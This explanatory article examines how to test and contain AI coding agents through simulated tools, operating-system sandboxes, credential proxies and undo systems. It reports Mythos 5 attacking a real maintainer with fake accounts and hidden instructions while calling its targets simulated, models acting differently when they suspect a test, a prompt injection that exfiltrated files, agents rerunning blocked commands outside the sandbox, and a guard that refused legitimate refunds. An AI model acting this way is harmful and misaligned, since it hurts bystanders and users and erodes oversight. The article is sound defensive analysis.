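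OpenAI combined a language model with real execution. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, wanted to know how a new model would behave in Codex without letting it touch live systems. They took about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees and had the new model continue them, while another model simulated its tools. The simulator could use four kinds of real information:

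- the original session, including the results of its tool calls
- the project's code as it was at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands that didn't need the network
- a database of tool results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

A separate model then saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked simulations made without the extra information 11.6% of the time. For simulations made with all four kinds, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

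The simulations were therefore convincing, but their results could still be wrong. Part of the improvement also came from running real commands. The shop could divide the work in the same way, running its tests in a container and simulating only the calls to outside services. The tests would then give real results, although the agent still wouldn't learn whether the migration would work in production.

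### False alarms and missed harm

A simulator can report harm that couldn't occur with the real tool. If the shop's agent tries to delete the customer table with a read-only login, PostgreSQL will reject the command. A simulator that doesn't model the login's permissions might report that the table is gone, and a tester would record damage that the real database would have prevented.

A simulation can also miss harm that would occur. A language model simulating `prisma migrate diff` might return a list of differences without mentioning that the real command would wipe the shadow database. If anyone uses the simulation to decide whether to run the real command, this error is more dangerous than a false alarm, which mostly wastes time.

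Imgrund and colleagues describe a cleanup script whose harm the simulator missed. The script used a variable called `GITHUB_WORKSPACE` to find the project folder. The simulator assumed that the variable was set, as it would be on GitHub's automated build machines. It wasn't set on the agent's machine, so the script deleted the contents of `/bin`, where Linux keeps basic system programs. An attacker could deliberately write a script that does harm only under conditions the simulator gets wrong.

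*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found that, across agent safety tests in general, agents behaved unsafely more often in more realistic environments than in less realistic ones that tested similar risks. This suggests that simplified tests miss some unsafe behavior. But the tests also differed in their tasks and scoring, so realism may not explain the whole difference.

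### When agents suspect a simulation

An agent may also behave differently if it notices that its environment is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two suspicions that can distort a test in opposite directions. An agent that thinks its tools are simulated may take more risks because nothing seems to be at stake, so the test overstates the danger. If the agent instead thinks someone is testing whether it behaves well, it may be more careful than usual, and the test understates the danger.

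Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and read the models' reasoning. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, the reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for each of the other six models.

Models can recognize many tests when asked. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Simulated continuations of real conversations were much harder to tell from real use.

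Better simulated tools don't remove every clue that an agent is being tested, because the task itself can look like a test. To separate the effect of the tools from that of the task, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) drew ordinary tasks in an ordinary environment from records of AISI's own work with Claude Code. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes other approaches, including one that replays a real agent session and adds the test at the end.

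The evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. But an obviously dangerous task might make a model both suspect a test and act more cautiously. In one episode, a model reasoned that the environment was a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but carried out the unsafe instruction.

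Researchers can test more directly how thoughts about being tested affect a model's behavior by adding them to its reasoning or removing them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which this changed how often models took covert actions, and a 2026 experiment on open-weight models that found small effects at most. The size of the effect probably depends on the model and the behavior.

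This uncertainty makes good results hard to interpret. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 never did. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the models had become safer or just better at recognizing tests.

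### Mistaking a live system for a test

An agent that mistakes a real environment for a simulated one can harm real people. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer of an open-source project who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted a malicious code change, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated.

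Part of the problem was that the summary of the model's earlier work used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so the mistake persisted after the original evidence was no longer in the conversation.

Järviniemi and colleagues later recreated the situation with simulated tools. They removed the misleading words from the summary and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet connection was live. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When they then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

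Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was fake. The most common was that the project contained a `CLAUDE.md` file, which holds instructions for Claude, although many human developers have one in their projects. In some answers, the model cited the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that would let the model continue its task. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they didn't have the training details to check.

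These experiments used cybersecurity challenges with the models' usual misuse filters off, so they don't show how often an ordinary coding agent makes this mistake. However, OpenAI found thoughts of simulation in real work too, in 0.76% of its internal traffic, according to the AISI report.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may not catch the error. Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

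An agent at the shop that mistakes the production database for a test copy may see no harm in emptying the customer table to try the migration again. An instruction to be careful may not help if the agent thinks it doesn't apply. If the agent's login worked only on the test copy, the command would fail on the production database whatever the agent believed.

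## What does an operating-system sandbox limit when commands really run?

An operating-system sandbox limits an agent's access to files and networks, whether or not the agent's model of its surroundings is accurate. The real program runs, so the agent gets real test results, but the operating system blocks any access outside the limits set by the user or the harness.

An operating-system sandbox prevents a lot of damage to files outside the project. It gives much less protection to the project itself, or to outside services that the agent has a key to.

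### How the kernel confines a process

The kernel is the central part of an operating system and controls the disk, the memory and the network. To open a file, a running program, or process, must send the kernel a request called a system call, and the kernel either opens the file or returns an error. A sandbox adds rules about which requests the kernel will grant.

A process passes these rules on to every process it starts. If the online shop's agent runs tests that load the new phone number package, the same limits apply to the package. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Git, package managers and test runners all inherit the limits in Codex. A sandbox can therefore stop deletions that a filter on command text would miss.

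On Linux, a small program called Bubblewrap builds a private view of the disk before it starts a command. Whoever sets it up lists the folders to include and makes each one read-only or writable. For the process, nothing else on the disk exists. A shortened version for the shop might be:

```text
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr
      --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop
      --unshare-net
      pytest
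```

The first line makes the installed programs readable, the second makes the project writable, the third cuts off the network, and the last is the command to run. Real lists are longer. In *Sandboxing AI agents in Linux*, Senko built a script for Claude Code by trial and error, with 28 read-only paths and three writable folders. It leaves the network open, partly because the agent has to contact its model.

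Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, restricts which paths a process can use without changing its view of the disk. A process can add Landlock rules to itself but can't remove them, so, as Zhong and colleagues point out, loosening the limits means restarting the process. Harnesses often combine Landlock with seccomp, which blocks selected system calls. In *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland describe how Cursor uses the two together and makes any file the user lists in `.cursorignore` unreadable.

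The equivalent on macOS is Seatbelt, which applies a profile of rules to a command and everything it starts. Apple introduced it in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, but Chrome still uses it.

### Containers and virtual machines

Programs in a container still send their system calls to the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which puts a second barrier between the agent and the host.

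| Approach | Barrier between the agent and the host | Start-up cost | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap, Landlock or Seatbelt | Rules in the host's kernel | Very small | Uses the tools already on the machine, though some fail under the rules |
| Container | Separate files and processes, with a shared kernel | Small, once someone has built the container's template | Runs Linux programs only, even on a Mac |
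| Virtual machine | A separate kernel | Largest, in both time and memory | Needs its own copy of the developer's tools |

Cursor's engineers chose Seatbelt for Macs because containers would have ruled out Mac programs and virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory. Newer products use small virtual machines, or microVMs, which are meant to start faster and use less memory. Docker now sells agent sandboxes that run in microVMs, each with its own kernel.

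gVisor, an intermediate option, is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles a container's system calls. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* calls it the strongest isolation that Gemini CLI offers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company uses gVisor to run code for its chat product.

The software company VirtusLab rates virtual machines the strongest option but estimates that they add ten times as much operational work. Senko uses Bubblewrap but accepts that neither it nor Docker containers are hardened against a determined attacker.

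The ranking matters less for ordinary accidents. A script that tries to delete the user's home directory will fail in all three, as long as that directory is outside the writable area. A stronger sandbox mainly helps against malicious code. All kinds of sandbox have had security flaws, so users need to install updates promptly.

Virtual machines have practical drawbacks too. The first version of Anthropic's Cowork ran the whole agent inside one, so the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Some business customers also objected that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. They can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that these don't replace live monitoring.

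### Claude Code's file and network limits

Claude Code's sandbox uses Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Anthropic says the sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file tools follow the harness's permission rules instead, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access.

By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. A few files inside the project stay read-only, including Claude Code's settings and Git's hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. If a command could change those files, it could give itself more permissions or leave behind code that would later run outside the sandbox.

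For the network, Claude Code uses a proxy, a program that passes traffic between the command and the internet. The proxy runs on the user's machine, outside the sandbox, and a sandboxed command has no other route out. When the shop's agent installs the phone number package, this happens:

1. The installer asks the proxy to connect it to the package registry.
2. The proxy looks for the registry's domain on a list of approved domains, which is empty at first.
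3. In Manual mode, the command waits while the user decides. The user can approve the domain for the session or permanently.
4. If the user agrees, the proxy makes the connection and the installation continues.

In auto mode, the agent names the domains a command needs, and a classifier reviews them along with the command. The classifier's approval lasts only until that command finishes.

The proxy doesn't normally decrypt traffic, so it can block a request based on its destination but not its contents.

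### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic considers a sandbox effective only if it limits both file and network access. Without a network limit, a malicious package could read the user's SSH key and send it to an attacker. Without a file limit, it could change a program that the user later runs outside the sandbox, where the network is open.

In a February 2026 internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code, with no limits on files or outgoing traffic in the way. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step was to send a file of cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeat runs. A filter for suspicious text in web pages or files wouldn't have helped, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic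 could have prevented this.

Claude Code's default sandbox would have provided only one of those protections. It lets commands read credential files anywhere on the machine unless the user has blocked access to those files, so the outcome would have depended on whether anyone approved the unfamiliar domain.

### How many prompts does a sandbox save?

A harness can safely ask for permission less often when a sandbox limits what commands can reach. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two products had different approval rules to begin with, so the difference between these figures doesn't show that one sandbox is better.

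Both figures come from vendors and count interruptions, so they don't show whether accidents became rarer. Users probably lost little by answering fewer prompts, because Anthropic found that Claude Code's users had been approving about 93% of them and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

### Six harnesses compared

Zhong and colleagues compared the sandboxes of six harnesses. The table shows their findings alongside the vendors' current documentation, except for OpenCode, where the only evidence is their comparison and the source-code study that found no isolation for its commands.

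| Harness | Zhong and colleagues' finding | Current default | Network access inside the sandbox by default | If the sandbox blocks a command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Optional | Off | Closed until someone approves a domain | The agent may retry outside the sandbox |
| Codex | On | On | Closed | The agent asks for approval to go beyond the limits |
| Cursor | On | On for commands that can work in it | Open to a built-in list of domains | The agent may rerun it outside after a classifier's review |
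| Gemini CLI | Optional | Off | Open in the standard macOS profile | The user sees a request for extra permissions |
| Copilot in VS Code | Optional | Off, and still a preview feature | Open | The agent may request wider access |
| OpenCode | None | No sandbox | No limit | Does not apply |

The split between default and optional sandboxes hasn't changed, but other details have. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux, and Zhong and colleagues also list Landlock. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now lists Bubblewrap and seccomp. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the recommended default since May 2026 has been a mode that sandboxes commands when possible and sends other calls to a classifier.

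Gemini CLI is now mainly a product for organizations. TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0* reported that Gemini CLI would stop serving individual subscribers and free users on June 18, 2026. In *An important update* (2026), Google promised continued access for organizations with a license and users with paid API keys.

Whether a sandbox limits network access matters as much as whether it is on by default. When a user turns on Gemini CLI's standard macOS profile, it limits where commands can write, but they can still read widely and send data anywhere. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* likewise warns that turning on the sandbox in VS Code doesn't block outgoing traffic. Users who assume a sandbox limits network access could leave their secrets exposed.

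Harnesses also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing. Claude Code then runs commands without the sandbox, unless the user or an administrator has changed a setting. The Copilot desktop app blocks the command, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*. Blocking is safer for an organization that relies on the sandbox, but less convenient because work stops until someone fixes the problem.

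### Running a blocked command outside the sandbox

Sandboxes also block commands that the user wants. When this happens in Claude Code, the agent can ask to run the command again without the sandbox. In Manual mode, the user sees a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. In auto mode, the classifier decides whether the command runs. With "bypass permissions" on, the command normally runs without a prompt.

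An earlier permission can also cover the rerun. Suppose the user once allowed all `curl` commands to avoid repeated prompts. If the sandbox later blocks a `curl` command, the agent can rerun it outside the sandbox without asking. Users can prevent this with a setting that turns off all such reruns.

Gemini CLI takes a narrower approach. It asks for only the folder or network access a command needs and grants it for one run, so the other limits stay in place.

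Cursor's engineers found that agents kept retrying blocked commands without asking for more access. The engineers changed the error messages to say which limit had blocked the command and, in some cases, to recommend requesting wider permissions. The agents then recovered much better. But a person or a classifier must judge each request correctly, and the request may leave out the information they need, as Codex's did when it asked to run commands with hidden destructive effects.

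Some tools fail so often in the sandbox that users permanently exclude them. In Claude Code, these include Docker and most database clients, and on macOS sometimes Terraform and GitHub's command-line tool. An excluded tool runs with the user's full access. Several of these tools are used to change databases, cloud infrastructure or shared repositories, so the commands that can do the most damage outside the machine are among the most likely to run without a sandbox.

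### Project files and readable secrets

The agent has to change the project to do its job, so the sandbox allows those changes. In most of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues studied, the damage stayed inside the project, where most sandboxes would have allowed it.

Turning on a sandbox can remove a check on project files. If the user lets sandboxed commands run automatically, a shell command can change a file without the prompt that Claude Code's Manual mode would show for an edit. Snapshots or a copy on another machine protect these files better.

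Some products limit the damage within the writable area. Codex makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, so a sandboxed command can't erase the local history, although the agent needs approval to record a new version. Cowork can attach a folder so that the agent may read and write files but not delete them, though it could still overwrite a file with nonsense.

Secrets need separate protection. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users must name them. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* states that sandboxed commands can read the user's SSH key folder by default. Since October 2026, users have been able to confine reads mostly to the project, but the agent can usually still read the project's `.env` file.

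### Keeping credentials outside

A program can't steal a key that never enters the sandbox, so the cloud version of Claude Code keeps the real GitHub credential outside it. When the agent pushes code, Git sends the request and a limited credential, made for this purpose, to a proxy. The proxy checks the request, including whether it goes to the permitted branch (a separate line of versions in the repository), then attaches the real credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

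Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs the project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts. This works for a secret needed only during installation, but not for one the agent needs later.

On a local machine, Claude Code can mask a credential by giving a command a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real credential in requests to approved hosts. If a malicious package sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker can't use it. Masking requires the user to let the proxy decrypt traffic. On macOS, it doesn't work for credential files, so Claude Code blocks access to those files instead.

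Keeping the key outside prevents theft, but the agent can still misuse the access the key provides. Approved domains carry a similar risk, as Anthropic learned from a security report about Cowork. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to work.

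Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only the session's own key. The company now describes an approved domain as a "capability grant", meaning that the agent can use everything the service offers. Cursor's built-in list is broad by that standard, since it includes `github.com` and Google's cloud services. An agent with a valid GitHub token could publish private code without contacting any unusual domain.

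### Can a sandboxed agent delete the customer table?

Suppose the shop's developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox and asks for the phone number column. The project's `.env` file contains the login for the production database.

At first, the sandbox would probably block the migration because most database drivers (the components that connect programs to databases) ignore the proxy, not because production is at risk. These drivers can't connect from inside the sandbox even if the user has approved the database's address. On Linux, a sandboxed command also can't connect directly to a test database running elsewhere on the developer's machine, so the agent can't easily try the migration there.

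The developer might then exclude the migration script from the sandbox, as Anthropic suggests for such tools. The script would run with the developer's full access, and the agent could have edited it beforehand. The sandbox wouldn't stop the script from deleting the customer table. Anthropic recommends a rule requiring the user to approve each run, but this helps only if the user reads the script first.

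In a container or virtual machine with an open network, the agent can connect to the production database without an exception and send `DROP TABLE customers` with the production login. Even when the sandbox is working correctly, the kernel allows the connection, and PostgreSQL accepts the command because the login is valid.

Some cloud hosts accept commands over the web, as Railway did from the agent at PocketOS. Once the user has approved such a host's domain, Claude Code's proxy forwards a request to delete the database just as it forwards a request to check its status. Masking the key doesn't help, because the proxy would add the real key to the deletion request.

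The cloud version's Git proxy is safer because it checks what the agent is trying to do as well as where the request is going. A database login's permissions can also limit what the agent does, but PostgreSQL normally lets only a table's owner add a column, and the owner can also delete the table. Any login that can run the shop's migration can therefore destroy its customer records, so the agent should have only the test copy's login.

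## What can be done about effects that cannot be undone?

The shop can keep its agent away from the production database, but somebody still has to run the migration there. The shop may also want the agent to rent a server, pay for a service or email customers, and neither a sandbox nor a file snapshot can undo those actions.

Developers can hold irreversible actions until the whole task has passed a check, or prepare a second action to offset the first. The service the agent is acting on can also help by waiting before it deletes anything permanently.

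### Which effects can a snapshot reverse?

It helps to sort side effects by what someone can do about them afterwards.

| Class | Example from the shop | What can someone do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | The agent deletes `models.py` | Bring the file back from a snapshot or another copy |
| Offset only by a new action | The agent starts a cloud server or makes a payment | Delete the server or ask for a refund |
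| Final | The agent posts a customer's address in public, or a customer reads a mistaken email | Limit further harm |

File snapshots, including those in YoloFS and Yan's system, cover only restorable effects, because they record only what is on the disk. If the agent starts a cloud server and the developer then restores a snapshot, the server keeps running and the host keeps charging for it. The restored folder may also lack the file where the agent recorded the server's name, which makes the server harder to find and delete.

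Whether an effect can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the action. A deleted cloud database can be restored only if the host or someone else has kept a copy. An email is easy to stop while it waits in a queue. Replacing a leaked password prevents further use of it, but doesn't recover data that someone has already copied.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides actions into reversible, compensable and irreversible ones. A compensating action, such as a refund, offsets an earlier one.

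### How Cordon delays outgoing actions

It is safest to deal with an irreversible effect before it happens. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that sits between the model and its tools and treats a whole task as one unit.

Local file changes go to a shadow copy, which the agent can read back as if the changes were real. Outgoing actions, such as chat messages, wait in an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results the content came from, and whether the action still needs approval.

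At the end of the task, Cordon checks the shadow copy and the outbox together. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the approved actions. If it fails, Cordon discards the file changes and cancels any actions still waiting.

Chen and colleagues write the condition for release as follows:

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

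Here, "commit" means applying the local changes and releasing the outgoing actions, and has nothing to do with recording a version in Git. The other symbols mean:

- $T$ is the whole task.
- $C_t$ is the set of constraints at time $t$: what the user currently wants, what the agent has permission to do, and the system's policy.
- $E$ is the set of outgoing actions.
- $W$ and $D$ are the local writes and deletions.

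Cordon may finalize a task only if the task satisfies the current constraints, every outgoing action is still waiting, and every local write and deletion is still reversible. The constraints must be current because permissions can change during a task. If the developer withdraws the agent's permission to email customers while an email is in the outbox, the email should fail the check, even though the agent had permission when writing it.

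Cordon decides whether a task is valid by applying rules about the task as a whole. One rule bars changes to a sensitive file based on untrusted text unless the task passes the check. Another limits each human approval to one action, one destination and a set period.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, propose a similar principle for agents that analyze data. Their system passes on the results of a step only after validating them, and discards failed attempts. They acknowledge that many outside services cannot reverse a request, so they promise rollback or compensation only for recoverable effects.

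### From a log file to a chat message

Chen and colleagues use the example of an agent investigating an outage to show why a check needs to cover the whole task. The agent reads a log containing an API key (a password for programs), summarizes the errors, writes a note about the repair, and drafts a Slack message to the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable by itself, but the message could disclose the key.

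Cordon handles the task like this:

1. When the agent reads the log, Cordon gives the result a label and records that it contains a secret.
2. When the agent summarizes the log, Cordon links the summary to the log.
3. The note about the repair goes into the shadow copy.
4. The Slack message goes into the outbox, with a link to the summary.
5. Before releasing anything, Cordon follows the links back from the message and finds the log.

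The chain looks like this, where $o$ stands for a result and $e$ for an outgoing action:

$$o_{\text{log}} \rightarrow o_{\text{summary}} \rightarrow e_{\text{Slack}}$$

The message fails the check if the Slack channel isn't authorized to receive material derived from the secret. Cordon checks where the text came from, whereas a filter that searches outgoing text for keys might miss one that the agent had split in two or encoded.

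The same rule could block a message that reveals no secret. "The checkout page ran out of memory" also comes from the log, so Cordon would have to treat it as derived from a secret. Someone would then have to approve the message, and if there were too many such requests, users would again approve them without reading.

Cordon also usually checks the message too late to stop the harness from sending the log, including the key, to the company hosting the model.

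### 45 risky workflows

Chen and colleagues used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to test Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action. The workflows involved changes to sensitive files, disclosures of secrets and mass deletions. Without protection, all 45 harmful actions went ahead, but Cordon intercepted every one before release.

For comparison, the researchers wrote programs called adapters, modeled on existing defenses such as prompt filters, sandbox rules and output scanners. The adapters stopped 14 of the harmful actions in time, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26.

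Two of the cases show why the whole-task check can do better. In one, a routine-looking helper command added data to the user's SSH configuration. Cordon ran the command against the shadow copy, detected the change and blocked it. In the other, a cleanup command deleted many files inside the project, where a sandbox would have allowed it. Cordon stopped the task because the number of deletions exceeded a limit. Such a limit wouldn't catch the deletion of one irreplaceable file.

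The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers built both the workflows and the adapters. They based the workflows on tasks common in existing benchmarks, but chose risks that Cordon's rules address and used those same rules to define violations. A product tuned for years might do better than an adapter modeled on its general approach.

The 14 out of 45 is a combined score for workflows that pair nine categories of defense with five kinds of risk, so each category accounts for only five cases. Using a sandbox, an output scanner and approval prompts together might stop more than using any one of them alone.

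All 45 workflows were risky, so they can't show how often Cordon stops harmless work. On samples from two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents scored 90% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% either way on the other. These scores show that the agents could finish their work with Cordon, but not how many approvals they needed.

Cordon's effect on speed depended on how the test program answered requests for approval. The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon, 31.4 seconds when the program approved every request and 23.6 seconds when it rejected them. Rejection saved time by cutting harmful tasks short, so ordinary work wouldn't benefit in the same way. Cordon also copies the project before running a command, which takes longer for larger projects.

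### When the next step needs a reply

An outbox works well for a message at the end of a task, but many outgoing actions return something the agent needs. Suppose the shop's agent asks a cloud host for a test server and then has to put the server's address in a settings file. While the request waits in the outbox, the server doesn't exist, so the agent has no address to put in the file.

Chen and colleagues don't explain what the agent receives in this situation. There are three obvious options, each with a drawback:

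- The harness could return an invented address. The rest of the task would then be a simulation, and the settings file would be wrong when Cordon applied it.
- The harness could release the request early. The agent would get a real address, but the server would already be running before anyone had checked the whole task.
- The harness could end the task at that point, check it, release the request and start a new task with the reply. This is the most cautious option, but a job with twenty such requests would need twenty checks.

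A placeholder can stand in for a value that isn't known yet if later steps only copy it. Terraform does something similar when it marks a server's ID as "known after apply" and fills it in later. But if the agent asks a colleague whether phone numbers should be required, it needs the answer to know which migration to write, so a placeholder won't work.

Cordon blocks network access by default, but a tool can declare that it needs access, and its commands can then reach approved hosts through a proxy. The installer for the shop's phone number package needs this access because it can't continue until the registry sends the files. Cordon records the traffic but doesn't hold these requests in an outbox. If a database host were on the approved list, a script could delete the database before the final check.

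Cordon's guarantees apply only to actions it can observe. If a plugin can't describe its effects, Cordon either rejects it or records the call as having crossed the boundary. If it records the call, it can only help with the cleanup.

### Sagas and compensating actions

When an action has to go ahead immediately, developers can instead plan how to offset it. The idea comes from databases, where a long transaction can hold up others who need the same data. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, and giving each one a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the steps already completed.

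For the shop, a saga might look like this:

| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a server | Delete the server | A charge for the time used |
| Pay for a phone-checking service | Cancel it and request a refund | Perhaps a cancellation fee |
| Email customers to ask for their phone numbers | Send a correction | Customers have read the first email |

If the job fails after the third step, the system normally undoes the steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, it should cancel the phone-checking service before deleting the server if the cancellation has to come from that server.

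The last column shows why compensating for an effect doesn't undo it. A refund may correct the customer's balance, but the bank statement still shows both the charge and the refund, and the customer was without the money in the meantime.

A programmer can write the compensating actions in advance for a fixed process such as an online checkout, but a coding agent decides its next step as it goes, so nobody knows beforehand which steps will need reversing. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by recording what the agent does.

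RAC adds an ordinary program to the harness, which logs every tool call and its result. When a call fails, the program does the following:

1. It tries the call again, if the problem looks temporary.
2. If that doesn't work, a language model looks for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If that also fails, RAC goes back through the log and runs a compensating action for each completed call, latest first.
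4. It tells the agent what failed and what it has reversed, so the agent can decide what to do next.

To cancel a flight, for instance, RAC has to pair `book_flight` with `cancel_flight`, which reverses it, and find the booking reference in the earlier reply. The developer can supply these pairs, or the toolmaker can add them to the tool's MCP description. Otherwise, RAC uses a language model to infer them, which brings back some of the guesswork that the log was supposed to remove.

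### Does automatic compensation work?

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with a plain agent, an agent whose prompt explained how to recover, and SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the whole task and its compensating actions in advance. Three of the tasks involved failures that the instructions didn't mention. Each system attempted each task three times, using Gemini 2.5 Flash.

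| Task | Plain agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, but the failures are permanent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book three flights when the third booking always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

RAC did best overall, but three attempts per task are too few to establish a reliable success rate. The flight task is the closest to the shop's problem, because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. When the researchers repeated that task with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three times, including RAC. They suspect the model hallucinated, but say they would need more results to draw firm conclusions.

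The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because its published code didn't run and Perera and colleagues had to repair it. In one additional test without limits on tokens or planning rounds, SagaLLM kept making new plans and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions. In a simulation this only wastes computing time, but with real services each of those actions could cancel something the user wanted.

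A more basic weakness is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. The researchers chose this rule because many harmless tools, such as a command that prints text, have no opposite. But sending an email has no opposite either, so RAC would treat it as harmless and could report a complete rollback after customers had read the email. A better rule would treat such a tool as possibly irreversible and ask the user. Perera and colleagues mention asking the user as an option for future work.

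Compensation also starts only when something detects a failure. By default, RAC does not compensate after a successful call, though developers can add their own checks for results that look wrong. At PocketOS, the request that deleted the database succeeded, so a system triggered only by errors would have done nothing. Yan's rule based on exit codes has much the same limitation.

Compensating actions need their own permissions. For example, to reverse the creation of a server, the harness needs a credential that can delete servers. If the agent can also use that credential, it gains a new way to cause damage. The developer can reduce this risk by giving the credential only to the recovery program and restricting it to deleting servers listed in that program's log.

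### STRATUS keeps only the repairs that help

STRATUS is a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. According to Kang and colleagues, it divides a repair into short stages and saves the state before each one. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken, and STRATUS keeps or reverses the changes based on a score for the fault's severity.

This avoids part of RAC's problem with successful calls, since a command can run without an error and still make the fault worse. But the score covers only what the system measures. If a repair ended an outage by deleting old customer records, and the score didn't depend on those records, STRATUS could keep the change.

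STRATUS has a safeguard against making a fault worse, which *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud reliability research, compares to a rollback mechanism. According to the review, the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

### Should a harness block whatever it can't reverse?

Before the agent acts, POLAR checks whether the action can be undone. A person first lists the tools that change data and describes how to reverse each one. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse it and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a compensating action scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0.

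For a compensating action, the score is

$$\phi = w \times (1 - w_{\text{loss}})$$

where $w$ is the person's confidence in the description and $w_{\text{loss}}$ represents what the compensation fails to recover. Suppose the shop's developer is 0.9 confident that deleting a rented server works, and sets the loss at 0.1 for the minimum charge. The score is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. POLAR's threshold is 0.80, so it allows the rental. With a loss of 0.2, the score would be 0.72 and POLAR would refuse.

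A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step reduces the score to 0. POLAR doesn't test the reversal, so an error in the person's description can let a harmful call through.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The four weaker models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two stronger ones got worse. The largest drop was 0.24, for one of the stronger models on the retail tasks.

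Blocking irreversible actions can prevent work that the user wants done. In the retail results with that model, POLAR refused 150 attempts to process the return of a delivered order, which is a normal part of a retailer's work. Similarly, the shop's developer eventually wants the agent to push the code.

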